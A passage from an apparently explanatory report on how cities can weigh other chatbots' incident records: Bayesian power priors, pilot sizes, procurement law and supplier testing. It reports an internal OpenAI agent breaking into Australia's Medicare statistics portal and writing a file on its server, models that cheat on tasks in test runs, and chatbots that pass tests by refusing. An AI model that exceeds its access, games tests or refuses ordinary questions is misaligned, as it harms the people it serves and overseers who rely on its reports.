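Poor detail in the record can do similar damage. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that decides whether a self-driving car should brake, which can fail by braking needlessly or by not braking when it should. They found that if the log counts failures without giving their type, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to use the data conservatively. A chatbot log that counts both refusals and invented deadlines as "inaccurate answers" also fails to separate types of failure.

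### Adding a closely watched pilot

Now let the city run a pilot of 100,000 conversations, follow up closely enough to find every serious error, and find none. The conversation count goes from 0.04 million to 0.14 million:

Gamma(1.6 + 0, 0.04 million + 0.1 million) = Gamma(1.6, 0.14 million)

The average falls from 40 to about 11 per million, and the chance of exceeding the limit falls from 87% to 46%. With the flat starting prior, that chance would fall only to 75%.

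Even at 46%, the pilot has moved the estimate a long way, because it is worth 100,000 fully observed conversations and the public record is worth only 4,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 40,000. In this example, a pilot of that size outweighs the record whenever the weight times the reporting fraction is below 0.025. That would be true of most chatbots if their errors are as hard to notice as a missed housing deadline.

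A pilot of 1,000 conversations would leave the chance at 87%. Getting back to the original 5% would take 360,000 conversations without a serious error, more than the city expects in its first year. The fall to 46% also depends on close monitoring. If the city noticed only half of the pilot's serious errors, the chance would fall only to 65%. Finding those errors means checking what happened to residents after they logged off, which costs more than reading transcripts.

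A pilot can also help estimate the reporting fraction, which nobody knows. If the city thinks it equally likely that the comparators' records contain all of the serious errors, half of them or one in ten, averaging the three answers for a weight of 0.1 gives a 41% chance of exceeding the limit. The chance of a clean pilot is about 70% if the records are complete and 13% if they contain one error in ten, so a clean result makes complete records more credible. After a clean pilot, the chance of exceeding the limit drops to about 11%. This reasoning holds only if the proposed chatbot resembles the comparators, because a clean pilot could equally mean that it is a better product.

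### Who sets the weight

The figure of 0.1 is arbitrary. The closest thing to a worked-out figure comes from self-driving cars. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) estimates what a car's clean winter record is worth in summer, when the assessor is 90% confident that conditions are no more dangerous. Under the most pessimistic prior that fits the assessor's stated beliefs, 1,000 clean winter scenarios could stand in for about 120 summer ones.

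That is an exchange rate of about 0.12 for the same car in the same city. A different supplier's chatbot would seem to deserve a lower one. The rate also isn't constant. With 200 clean summer scenarios, adding the 1,000 winter ones raised the assessor's confidence from 84% to 90%, but further winter driving added little. The assessor's beliefs set a ceiling that more old evidence can't raise. The power prior has no such ceiling, so a huge record can outweigh a pilot even when it is given a small weight.

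The weight given to earlier data can determine the result. Ibrahim and Chen re-analysed a trial of the drug AZT in 183 people with clotting disorders, borrowing data from an earlier trial with 823 participants. The plausible range for the drug's effect included no effect when the earlier trial ended up with an average weight of 0.09, but excluded it at 0.53. They advise against relying on a single set of prior parameters.

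*The Power Prior*, a later review by Ibrahim, Chen and colleagues, recommends always running the analysis at weights of 0 and 1 as well. For the city, with a flat start and the clean pilot, a weight of 0 gives a 37% chance of exceeding the limit. A weight of 1 gives practically 0% if the records are complete and practically 100% if they contain one error in ten.

Estimating the weight from the data instead is unreliable. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (Shen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for a common class of models, a learned weight eventually falls to zero if the old and new data differ at all, and doesn't settle at one even when they fully agree. When errors are rare, a pilot with no errors also provides too little information to learn much about the weight.

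It is better to make this judgement openly and early. In its 2026 draft, the FDA asks companies to specify in advance how they will build the prior, and says it can help to fix the details before seeing the results they will borrow. A city could likewise use the comparison of uses, users, models and safeguards to agree on a range of weights before looking up the incident counts. *Quantitative Evidence Synthesis with Power Priors*, a thesis, tested a Delphi procedure for setting such weights, in which experts ranked and weighted four past studies, gave reasons, saw each other's anonymous replies and could revise their weights.

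Sources differ somewhat on whether regulators tolerate fixed weights. *Bayesian dynamic borrowing in group-sequential design for medical device studies* describes arbitrary predetermined weights as strongly discouraged. In its 2026 draft, however, the FDA includes the fixed-weight power prior among its methods, praising its simplicity but warning that it may perform worse than methods that adjust to the new data.

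Borrowing from a similar system's record carries a risk whatever weight the record is given. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* argues that outside data typically can't make a trial more likely to detect a real benefit if the risk of a false positive has to stay strictly controlled. If the city relies on a borrowed record to run a shorter pilot, it is more likely to approve a bad chatbot whenever that record is misleading.

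### When the comparators disagree

The three invented chatbots had 2, 3 and 6 errors per million. If all three had the same true rate, counts that far apart would arise about 29% of the time, so pooling them is defensible. But pooling hides how much the result depends on which chatbot the city uses. If the city borrowed the same 400,000 conversations' worth of evidence from the second chatbot alone, the chance of exceeding the limit would be 1%, compared with 14% if it borrowed from the third alone.

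One remedy is to give each record its own weight, which Ibrahim and Chen allowed for in 2000. The record of a chatbot that uses the same language model and documents as the proposed one could get a weight of 0.2, and that of a less similar chatbot 0.02. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) reviews versions in which the weights differ by source but still depend on one another.

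Another remedy is a hierarchical model, which estimates how much the comparators differ from one another and treats the new system as one more member of the group. Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The relationship between the power prior and hierarchical models*, call this approach the "gold standard" for combining studies and connect the power prior to it mathematically. With only three comparators, however, there is very little data for estimating that variation, so the result depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions.

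A comparator can also match the proposed system in one part of the risk and differ in another. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) splits expected loss into the chance that a system fails, the chance that a failure causes harm given how automated the system is, and the severity of the harm. The record of a staff assistant built on the same model may be a fair guide to how often the proposed chatbot will invent a rule, but a poor guide to how often an invented rule will harm someone. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a partial version of the power prior that borrows only what the old and new data have in common.

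### New versions and new attacks

If a supplier replaces the model underneath a chatbot, the four million conversations on record come from a product that is no longer sold. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues name software updates and retraining as changes that make past evidence uncertain, but their calculation doesn't yet cover them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the approach to a new version of a self-driving car, using partial knowledge of how the old and new failure rates relate. It also argues against basing safety decisions on a trend line. A supplier's chart of falling error rates is therefore a reason to expect improvement, but it doesn't measure the next version's error rate.

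A sensible rule would be to cut the record's weight sharply at each change of model and restore it only if the new version passes the same tests as the old one. Discounting an old record is as reasonable when the record is bad as when it is good, because an upgrade may have fixed the recorded errors.

Deliberate attacks are harder to estimate because the Gamma-Poisson model assumes a steady rate, and people who extract other residents' data from chatbots change their methods when one stops working or a better one appears. A year without a successful attack may mean that nobody tried. It makes more sense to leave attacks out of the rate and test the new system for the weaknesses that past attacks exposed.

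Systems can also fail accidentally in ways that no record contains. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) points out that even unlimited observation of a system in use may miss some of its failure modes. It develops a running upper bound on the probability that the next output contains a kind of failure not seen before. Such a bound would complement the city's error rate, which counts familiar and unfamiliar errors together.

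### Letting the pilot overrule the record

A serious weakness of fixed weights is that the comparators' good record can outweigh a bad pilot. If the city's 100,000 conversations contain three serious errors, the observed rate is 30 per million, three times the limit. Yet with complete records and a weight of 0.1, the posterior is Gamma(4.6, 0.5 million), and the chance that the true error rate exceeds the limit is only 37%.

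A mixture prior reduces this problem. It combines the borrowed curve with a vague one that covers a much wider range of rates, and gives each a starting share. The FDA's 2026 draft interprets the shares as the probability that each source applies. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) likewise reads a share of 0.2 for the vague part as a 20% chance that old and new data conflict. After the pilot, the shares change according to how well each part predicted the result:

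new share of the borrowed part = s × P₁ ÷ (s × P₁ + (1 − s) × P₂)

Here s is the borrowed part's old share, and P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of the observed result under the borrowed and vague parts. Suppose s is 50% and the vague part is Gamma(1, 0.02 million), which has a mean of 50 errors per million. The probability of three errors is 1.4% under the borrowed part and 9.6% under the vague part, so the borrowed part's share falls to 0.014 ÷ (0.014 + 0.096), or about 13%.

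| | Before the pilot | No errors in 100,000 | Three errors in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the borrowed part | 50% | 81% | 13% |
| Chance of exceeding the limit, mixture | 44% | 8% | 89% |
| Chance of exceeding the limit, fixed weight alone | 5% | 2% | 37% |

The mixture responds sensibly to bad news only if the analyst limits the vague part to a believable range of error rates. A default from drug trials has no such limit. *Qualify-Then-Borrow* (2026), a framework for trials, uses a vague part that treats every response probability from 0% to 100% as equally likely. That is reasonable for the share of patients who respond to a drug. For serious chatbot errors, it spreads belief over absurd rates, such as one error in every two conversations, and gives three errors in 100,000 conversations a probability of only one in 100,000. The borrowed part's share would then rise above 99.9%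 after the bad pilot, and the answer would be 37% again.

The framework's other lesson applies better here. It has analysts check that an outside source is suitable before borrowing from it, and doesn't treat agreement between results as sufficient evidence of that. A comparator and a pilot can both have zero recorded errors because nobody was checking for them.

### Declining to estimate

Sometimes the inputs are too uncertain to support a useful estimate. If the city believes that somewhere between one in two and one in a thousand of the comparators' errors were recorded, the 4 recorded errors per million imply a true rate between 8 and 4,000 per million. The top of that range is 500 times the bottom, and Mengesha and colleagues abstain at a factor of 100. A weighted average could still produce a precise-looking figure, but it would mostly reflect how the analyst spread belief across the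 range.

Srivastava and Sah sensibly suggest starting from base rates in the relevant field and refining them as incidents accumulate. But in their case study, they infer that the trading firm Knight Capital's 2012 software deployment had a 98% chance of failing. They get this figure by dividing the $440 million the firm lost to the faulty software by an assumed exposure and an assumed chance of harm. They picked the case because the loss had already happened, and one failure can't be used to work out how many similar deployments went smoothly.

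A city in this position can set aside the public record and rely on the pilot alone. By the rule of three, 100,000 closely monitored conversations without a serious error give an upper bound of 30 serious errors per million, still three times the city's limit.

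## What may a public buyer lawfully do with another system's record?

A city might conclude that a bidder's chatbot will probably exceed its limit of 10 serious errors per million conversations and still have no lawful way to act on that estimate. Procurement law restricts the reasons for which a public buyer can reject a bidder. A company rejected for a reason the law doesn't allow can challenge the decision in court or before a review body.

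A public buyer can, within limits, hold a company's own past performance against it. It cannot mark a bidder down because a rival's chatbot gave bad advice, but it can use the rival's failure as the basis for a requirement or test that every bidder must meet. In its competition, the hypothetical city could count the wrong answers from New York's MyCity chatbot only against a bidder that had supplied MyCity.

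### The United States

A US federal agency may award a contract only to a "responsible" source. By statute, such a source must have, among other things, a satisfactory performance record and a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics. The agency's contracting officer judges the likely winner against this definition on a pass-or-fail basis.

Evaluators usually also compare the bidders' past performance. Under the long-standing text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rules for federal purchasing, they must consider how recent and relevant the information is, its source and context, and the general trend in performance. If the agency opens negotiations, it must raise any adverse information that the bidder has not had a chance to answer. By statute, evaluators may not rate a bidder with no past performance information favorably or unfavorably on this factor. A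 start-up whose chatbot has never been used therefore gains no points for having no recorded incidents, which is consistent with the rule of three.

President Trump ordered a rewrite of the FAR in April 2025. Agencies have been applying shorter text through "deviations", temporary departures from the old rules, before formal rulemaking. The rewrite cannot remove what Congress put in statute, such as the definition of a responsible source. Details such as how evaluators judge relevance depend on which text governs the solicitation.

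The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, has published its own rules under the rewrite. Under GSA (2026), an officer who finds a company not responsible must tell the company in writing and explain why, so that it can correct the problem before the next competition. Officers should also avoid finding the company not responsible again based on the same past performance information. Several rejections for one old failure could amount to "de facto debarment", which means banning a company without following the required procedure.

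That procedure is demanding. The company has 30 days to respond to a proposed debarment and can ask for the evidence. If it raises a genuine dispute over important facts, an official normally holds a hearing, where witnesses face cross-examination, and decides which version of the facts is more likely than not. Hearsay is admissible, so an agency could submit a news story from an incident database. The official would decide how much weight to give it, probably little if the story names neither the affected user nor the software version.

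These rules bind federal agencies. Cities follow state and local law, and many states also require the bidder to be "responsible". A city that spends federal grant money generally has to consider the contractor's integrity and past performance too.

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda that add rules for AI. M-25-21, which covers the use of AI, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it and stop using it if it falls short. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), applies to solicitations issued after 1 October 2025, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. A further memorandum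 in December 2025 added contract terms on the accuracy and political neutrality of language models.

The duty to test depends on how an agency will use a system, whoever supplies it. An agency planning a benefits chatbot can therefore base its test questions on the failures of any chatbot, including one from a company that isn't bidding.

A newer memorandum, M-26-12, may discourage unusual requirements. According to GovWin IQ's *OMB Pressures Agencies Away from Custom Solutions Toward Commercial Offerings* (2026), OMB is increasing its scrutiny of agencies that choose customised contracts over commercially available products. A requirement that forces every supplier to rebuild its chatbot could attract that scrutiny, so a test of off-the-shelf products should be easier to defend.

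### The European Union

Directive 2014/24 sets the EU's main rules for public contracts, which member states write into their own law. It allows a buyer to exclude a company for "significant or persistent deficiencies" in meeting a substantive requirement of an earlier public contract, but only if those deficiencies led to early termination, damages or a comparable sanction. This ground does not apply if another city's chatbot gave 200 wrong answers but that city kept paying for it without complaint.

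The limit to terminated contracts exists because termination means that an earlier buyer judged the evidence strong enough to act on, even though the supplier could contest the decision. But many real failures never qualify, because cities often let a disappointing contract expire instead of ending it early.

This ground for exclusion generally expires three years after the event. A supplier can also avoid exclusion through "self-cleaning", which means showing that it has paid or agreed to pay compensation, cooperated with investigators to clarify the facts, and taken concrete technical, organisational and staffing measures to prevent a repeat. Under the Directive's preamble, minor irregularities should lead to exclusion only in exceptional circumstances, though repeated ones can raise doubts about a supplier's reliability.

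A separate ground, grave professional misconduct, also covers conduct outside public contracts. The buyer has to demonstrate by appropriate means that the misconduct makes the company's integrity questionable. A wrong answer from a language model is rarely misconduct, but hiding a known fault from customers might be.

Buyers can also set minimum standards for bidders, which the Directive calls selection criteria. These may cover only a company's standing to carry on its trade, its finances, and its technical and professional ability, and they must be proportionate to the contract. The proof of ability that a buyer may demand includes references from recent contracts and a description of the company's measures for ensuring quality, but the Directive doesn't list a full incident log. The hypothetical city could use the description of quality measures to ask how a supplier finds and corrects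 wrong answers.

A public buyer can use another supplier's incidents in preliminary market consultation and in the technical specifications, which may describe the performance it needs. If MyCity failed because users typed "nyc" in lower case, a European city could require correct answers to misspelled and badly punctuated questions. It couldn't write the specification so that only one company's product would fail.

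The European Commission planned to propose a replacement for the 2014 rules in 2026. Any proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, so Directive 2014/24 remains the law for purchases in late 2026.

### The United Kingdom

The Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, covers most UK public buying outside devolved Scottish bodies. Its grounds for excluding suppliers are either mandatory, such as certain crimes, or discretionary. One discretionary ground covers a breach of contract that led to termination, damages or a settlement. It also covers a supplier that performed poorly, had a proper opportunity to improve and didn't take it. Another covers professional misconduct that brings the supplier's integrity into question.

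Under the Act, a buyer can exclude a supplier on a discretionary ground only if it also judges that the circumstances behind that ground are continuing or likely to occur again. It can weigh the supplier's steps to prevent a repeat and the time that has passed, and it must give the supplier a reasonable chance to make its case. A supplier that has replaced the language model behind a failed chatbot can reasonably argue that the old errors won't recur, and the buyer would need a test result or a similar recent failure to answer that argument.

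Ministers can also investigate a supplier and put it on a public debarment list, and the supplier can challenge its listing in court. Buyers must exclude a company listed on a mandatory ground and may exclude one listed on a discretionary ground.

The Act also produces a better public record than news stories do. For most contracts above £5 million, buyers must set at least three performance indicators and publish the supplier's results at least once a year. They must also publish certain serious breaches. But many AI purchases will be too small for the indicator requirement. The Federation of American Scientists puts the median value of more than 600 US state AI contracts at about $1 million, far below the British threshold.

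| | What can count against a bidder | What the buyer needs | How it can use other suppliers' records |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | Performance on earlier contracts; integrity | Relevant information and documented reasons | Market research, requirements and tests |
| EU | Serious failures under earlier public contracts; grave professional misconduct | A termination, damages or comparable sanction, or proof of the misconduct | Market consultation, specifications and award criteria |
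| UK | Serious breach or uncorrected poor performance; professional misconduct | The same kind of evidence, plus a continuing problem or a likely repeat | Market engagement, specifications and award criteria |

The developer of the underlying language model fits awkwardly into the middle columns. In the EU and the UK, when a bidder relies on another company to show that it is qualified, the buyer can check that company and require the bidder to replace it. But a contractor that licenses a model usually treats it as a component and doesn't cite the developer's experience as its own. The developer's record would then be a reason to test the model, but usually not a reason to exclude the contractor.

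### Why a raw count is a poor reason for rejection

Suppose three companies bid for the hypothetical city's chatbot, and the city has these invented figures:

| | Bidder A | Bidder B | Bidder C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations so far | 6,000,000 | 300,000 | 0 |
| Recorded serious errors | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Recorded errors per million | 2 | 10 | Unknown |

If the city rejects the bidder with the most recorded errors, it will reject A. But A's recorded error rate is a fifth of B's, and nobody knows anything about C.

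A would have several complaints, much the same in all three legal systems. Equal treatment requires a buyer to treat bidders in comparable positions alike and to take account of relevant differences. The count doesn't adjust for A having answered 20 times as many questions as B. It would also put A at a disadvantage if A's customers look harder for errors.

Proportionality means that a measure should suit its purpose and go no further than necessary. The city wants a chatbot that won't misstate deadlines. It could ask all three products the same questions about deadlines, which would be less drastic than rejecting A and would also test C.

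Because buyers must give reasons for their decisions, a buyer that relied on an incident count without usage figures would soon have to defend it. In the EU, a losing bidder can ask why it lost, and the buyer must answer within 15 days. UK buyers send bidders a summary of how they assessed each tender, and US agencies give many losing bidders a debriefing. A bidder marked down for "twelve recorded incidents" could ask how many conversations that covers, and a buyer that cannot answer has not shown that the number is meaningful.

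If the buyer published the count in advance as a scoring rule, bidders would know the rule, but the count would still reflect publicity and sales as well as safety. In the EU and the UK, award criteria must also relate to the contract.

A single well-documented incident can be a much stronger reason to reject a bidder than a high incident count. Suppose the city's published requirements say that no resident may see another's case file. A's log shows that the current version let this happen last month, and A has no fix. The city can reject A because the product doesn't meet the requirement, and it would reject any other bidder with the same fault.

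### The requests to keep Grok out of US agencies

Campaigners have tried to use one supplier's incident history to change federal buying. In August 2025 more than 30 groups asked OMB director Russell Vought to block federal use of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, as Axios (2025) reported. They cited bias, hate speech and a lack of safety testing. Public Citizen's *New Letter Calls on OMB to Block Grok Implementation* gives their legal argument that OMB's guidance requires agencies to stop using an AI system if they cannot properly reduce its risks.

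The GSA then signed an agreement making Grok available to every federal agency for 42 cents each. The groups wrote again on 29 October. According to Public Citizen (2025), the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, had acknowledged in testimony that Grok's reported behaviour contradicted the president's order against "woke AI" and both April memoranda. If the campaigners' reading of his testimony is accurate, their complaint had support from inside the government.

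A third letter followed in February 2026, after Grok produced sexual images of real people without their consent. Public Citizen (2026) cites a reported rate of about one such image per minute on 28 December 2025. The letter describes "systemic failures" in xAI's ability to enforce basic protections.

Buying decisions moved in the opposite direction from what the campaigners wanted. The campaigners say OMB answered neither of the first two letters, according to a Decrypt article that the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC republished. Meanwhile, agencies gained the option to buy Grok through the GSA, alongside Gemini, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Claude. xAI had already won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, before the first letter.

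The campaigners' evidence was better than a raw count of incidents because it concerned the supplier's own product, and the harm was severe enough that a buyer hardly needs to know the incident rate to take it seriously. Their request for a government-wide ban was harder to fit to the guidance, because the duty to stop in M-25-21 applies to particular high-impact uses. An agency that uses Grok to summarise meeting notes could say that it faces none of the risks in the letters.

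A post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's site argues instead that the failures were foreseeable, because the groups had raised concerns about Grok's safeguards months earlier. This is a strong objection to a general agreement, because a product can be offered under one without anyone having to assess the risks of a particular use. The GSA could have limited the agreement to text, or asked xAI for evidence that the government version refused such requests.

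The campaigners also had little power to force an answer. Under US law, only an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest can protest a federal award, and remedies in the EU and the UK are also mainly available to suppliers. If OMB had barred Grok without good reasons, xAI could have sued. People whose images Grok had altered could not challenge the purchase in the same way. A poorly justified rejection is therefore riskier for an official than a poorly justified approval.

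### The Medicare portal breach

Australia's case began early on 19 June 2026, when an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI wasn't selling the government anything. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

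OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tips from the public. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

The government's response was mostly about regulation. In November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and announced a new AI safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which quotes the recommendations, mentions mandatory reporting with deadlines and a possible crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. Ministers plan to introduce legislation in 2027.

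None of the measures in these accounts changes what Australian agencies may buy or from whom. The government hasn't released the full review, which could include a recommendation on buying. The measure closest to commercial pressure was closer scrutiny of data centre approvals, which The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) listed among the likely consequences.

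Leaving purchasing decisions unchanged is defensible on the technical facts, because a research agent without the normal safeguards is a poor comparison for a chatbot built on one of OpenAI's public models. The EU exclusion ground for poor performance would not apply because no public contract was involved. The misconduct grounds in the EU and the UK would require more than an accident, and OpenAI described the breach as unintentional.

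The delay is more relevant to a buyer than the break-in. OpenAI took 29 days to warn the owner of a vulnerable public website. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that it had learned to give notice even with partial information. A chatbot supplier that discovers it has been misquoting deadlines faces the same kind of choice about when to give notice. A city negotiating with OpenAI, or with a contractor that depends on it, would have good reason to ask who must tell whom, and within how many hours.

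### The penalty on honest reporting

Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Kwon also agreed the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents with its agents, and it was spending more than $500,000 a day searching its records for others. OpenAI would rank near the top of any tally of such incidents, partly because it searched for them.

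Suppose two chatbot suppliers each had 40 serious errors last year. One checks what happened to residents afterwards, finds 30 errors and reports them all. The other reads only complaints, finds four and reports those. If a city deducts a point per reported error, the careful supplier loses 26 more points for the same number of errors, and the easiest way for it to improve its score is to stop checking.

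The opposite policy, ignoring reported incidents so as not to discourage reports, is no better. Residents who need housing support can't apply to another government instead. If a supplier discloses that its chatbot invents deadlines and a city buys it without checking whether the fault remains, the disclosure doesn't protect a resident who loses her rent support because of an invented deadline. The Grok letters make a similar point about harms that were already public.

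The two arguments conflict only if the city treats a report as a mark against the supplier. It can instead use the report as information about a fault and judge the supplier on whether it fixed the fault. Under EU self-cleaning and the UK factors, buyers already consider the supplier's response, and the GSA's written notice gives a rejected company the chance to correct the problem. In both the EU and the UK, a supplier can also face exclusion for giving a buyer false or misleading information during a competition. This deters lying only if the buyer asks a precise question and can check the answer, and "Have you had any AI incidents?" is too vague to check.

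Candour is only a limited defence for a supplier. A supplier could publish dozens of trivial mistakes to look transparent while keeping quiet about a serious one. A supplier that promptly reports a severe fault it can't fix should still lose the contract, because the chatbot is still dangerous.

Mandatory reporting would narrow the gap between the two suppliers but not close it because, as with medical devices, a company can report only the errors it has noticed. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

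The Australian review also recommended exploring protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses. It compared them to the country's existing "Limited Use" rules, which restrict what agencies can do with information that companies volunteer after a cyberattack. If such a protection barred public buyers from using a disclosed incident at all, a city might have to ignore a fault it knew about. A narrower rule could stop buyers from rejecting a company because it had filed a report, but still let them test for the fault and reject the product if the fault remains.

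## What should a buyer ask for, test and write into the contract?

A city can test for a fault only after hearing about it, and the company selling a chatbot usually knows the most about its faults. The hypothetical city can get some of this information from bidders before the award, check part of it with its own tests and a pilot, and use the contract to keep receiving information after launch.

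### Questions a supplier can answer precisely

A useful question names the event, the version and the period. The city could ask every bidder to list, for each version in public use since January 2025, the wrong answers that cost a resident money or an entitlement, or nearly did. Four more questions make that list usable:

| Question | A useful answer | An answer to send back |
|---|---|---|
| What serious errors has each version made? | Date, version, what the resident lost, how it happened | One total for the whole product |
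| How many conversations has each version handled? | Monthly counts for each customer | "Millions of users" |
| How do you find wrong answers? | Random checks, with the number of conversations checked | "Customers tell us" |
| What did you change after each error? | The fix, its date and the test that confirmed it | "Resolved" |
| Which public bodies use the product, or used to? | The full list, including customers who left | Three references of the supplier's choosing |

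How a bidder detects errors affects the meaning of all its other answers. Suppose a bidder has four serious errors on record in two million conversations, all from complaints. That is 2 per million, well under the city's limit of 10. But the bidder's staff have also traced what happened to residents after 20,000 randomly chosen conversations and found two serious errors that nobody had complained about, a rate of 100 per million. With only two events, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 360 per million, but even the bottom of that range is above the limit.

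The random check also lets the city estimate the reporting fraction, which public records almost never contain. In this example, complaints caught around 2% of serious errors, and probably no more than 17%. A bidder that read only complaints would have offered 2 per million in good faith.

Some suppliers will refuse to name customers or disclose counts. The city can still learn most of what it needs by accepting the figures in confidence, or totals by version without customer names. A start-up with no customers will have almost nothing to report, so the city has to rely on tests.

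A buyer can check the supplier's account by calling another city that uses the chatbot. The best person to call is whoever handles complaints, since the manager who bought the system has a reason to defend it. The buyer should ask how many conversations the chatbot handles, who checks its answers, and what staff had to correct in the documents they loaded. If a caseworker in that city remembers errors that the supplier didn't list, the buyer has reason to doubt the rest of the list.

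### What the templates cover

Few cities have the staff to write such questions from scratch. The GovAI Coalition, a network of state and local governments that San José helped start, publishes free templates, including an AI FactSheet and a model vendor agreement. On the FactSheet, a supplier describes its system under headings such as purpose, training data and performance.

A form like this describes one version of the system on the day someone filled it in, but an incident history keeps growing and covers several versions. The city should therefore attach the five questions as an appendix and require the supplier to update the answers at every renewal. It should also check how the vendor agreement defines an incident. Many technology contracts define incidents as security breaches, so a chatbot could misquote deadlines for a year without the supplier having to report it.

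The federal government's own contract language has a similar gap. GSA's draft clause for AI purchases, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required contractors to hand over, on request, documents covering known biases, limitations, "truthfulness concerns" and performance metrics. The list did not mention past incidents or volume of use, though an agency could have asked about both under a catch-all for other information needed to judge the system's performance and risks. But the duty applied to existing commercial documentation, so a supplier that had never counted its incidents would have had no figures to hand over. The final version still lets the government ask for testing methods, according to *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026).

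### Turning an incident into a test

Staff turn an incident elsewhere into a test in three steps. First, they state how the failure came about. Then they write cases that would trigger the same mechanism in the planned setting. Finally, they set a pass mark before anyone runs the test.

| Incident elsewhere | Likely mechanism | Cases for a benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| New York's MyCity chatbot said landlords could refuse tenants with housing vouchers | The model supplied a plausible rule that its documents did not contain | Ask about programmes the city doesn't run and rules its documents leave out |
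| MyCity answered a tidy question but not the same question with its words out of order | Sensitivity to wording | Ask each real question five ways, with misspellings and missing words |
| Air Canada's chatbot described a refund rule that the airline's own web page contradicted | The answer did not follow its source | Compare each stated deadline with the page the chatbot links to |
| A heart monitor reported a "normal" rhythm during heart attacks | Users read a narrow result as a general all-clear | Ask residents what they would do after reading "I found no matching programme" |

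The mechanism in the second column is often a guess, because few incident reports include the system's logs. If the guess is wrong, the city spends an afternoon asking irrelevant questions. The last test needs people as well as software, because a correct answer can still cause the harm through its wording.

A pass mark of "no errors" is tempting but arbitrary. The city can instead work back from its limit:

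serious errors per million = times the situation arises per million conversations × failure rate × chance that a failure costs a resident something

Suppose residents ask about income limits in one conversation in 100, or 10,000 times per million conversations. One wrong answer in 20 leads to a loss, and the city allots 2 of its 10 permitted errors per million to this mechanism. The failure rate must then stay below 2 ÷ (10,000 × 0.05), or 0.4%. By the rule of three, 750 questions without a failure would show that with 95% confidence. If residents asked about income limits in only one conversation in 1,000, the failure rate could be as high as 4%, and 75 questions would be enough.

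A longer test that allows a few failures is less likely to reject a good product. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.1%, well below the 0.4% threshold, has only a 47% chance of answering all 750 questions correctly. If the city asks 2,000 questions and allows up to three failures, a pass still supports the conclusion that the failure rate is below 0.4%, and this chatbot would pass about 86% of the time.

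All of these figures assume that the questions are independent, and two thousand rewordings of ten cases mostly test just those ten cases. A chatbot can also pass by refusing to answer, so the test should include many ordinary questions with known answers and set a limit on refusals. Since answers can change from one attempt to the next, staff should ask some questions more than once.

The city should publish the topics and pass marks with the solicitation so that bidders know the rules, but keep the test questions secret so that nobody can tune a chatbot to them. GSA's draft likewise treated the government's benchmarks as government data, which the agency had no obligation to disclose, and required contractors to provide tools for running them automatically.

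### What a test failure rate leaves out

Unlike incident counts, test results can be expressed as failure rates, because the tester decides how many times to run the system. For example, a testing firm might run several AI models through the same 25 scenarios and report that one supplier's larger model cheats on its task in 1% of runs and its smaller model in 8%.

Every model faced the same scenarios, so publicity and popularity can't distort this comparison as they distort incident counts. An eightfold gap between two models from one company would be a good reason to ask bidders which model they use, not just which company made it.

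The percentages would still be a poor guide to the rate in a benefits office, because they depend on which 25 scenarios the firm chose. If each scenario had the same number of runs, a model could score 1% by cheating in 25% of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. A buyer whose work resembled that one scenario would see a rate of 25%, and buyers whose work resembled the others would see none. Cheating on a task is also a different failure from misquoting a rule. And the test covers models, while the city is buying a product with its own documents, filters and instructions.

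Tests that the city derives from incidents have the same limits. They measure failures that someone has already noticed, in conditions that staff have imagined. A chatbot could pass all of them and still harm residents in a way that no database has recorded and only real use can reveal.

### How large a pilot, and what to do instead

A pilot tests the chatbot in real use, but by the rule of three the city would need 300,000 conversations without a serious error to show that the chatbot meets the limit on such errors. That is the whole first year's use, so the pilot would not end until the contract was up for review.

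Requiring a clean record also rejects many acceptable products. A chatbot with 5 serious errors per million conversations, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300,000 conversations without a serious error. A chatbot would have to be almost 60 times as safe as the city requires to have a 95% chance. Three alternatives are more practical, and the city can combine them.

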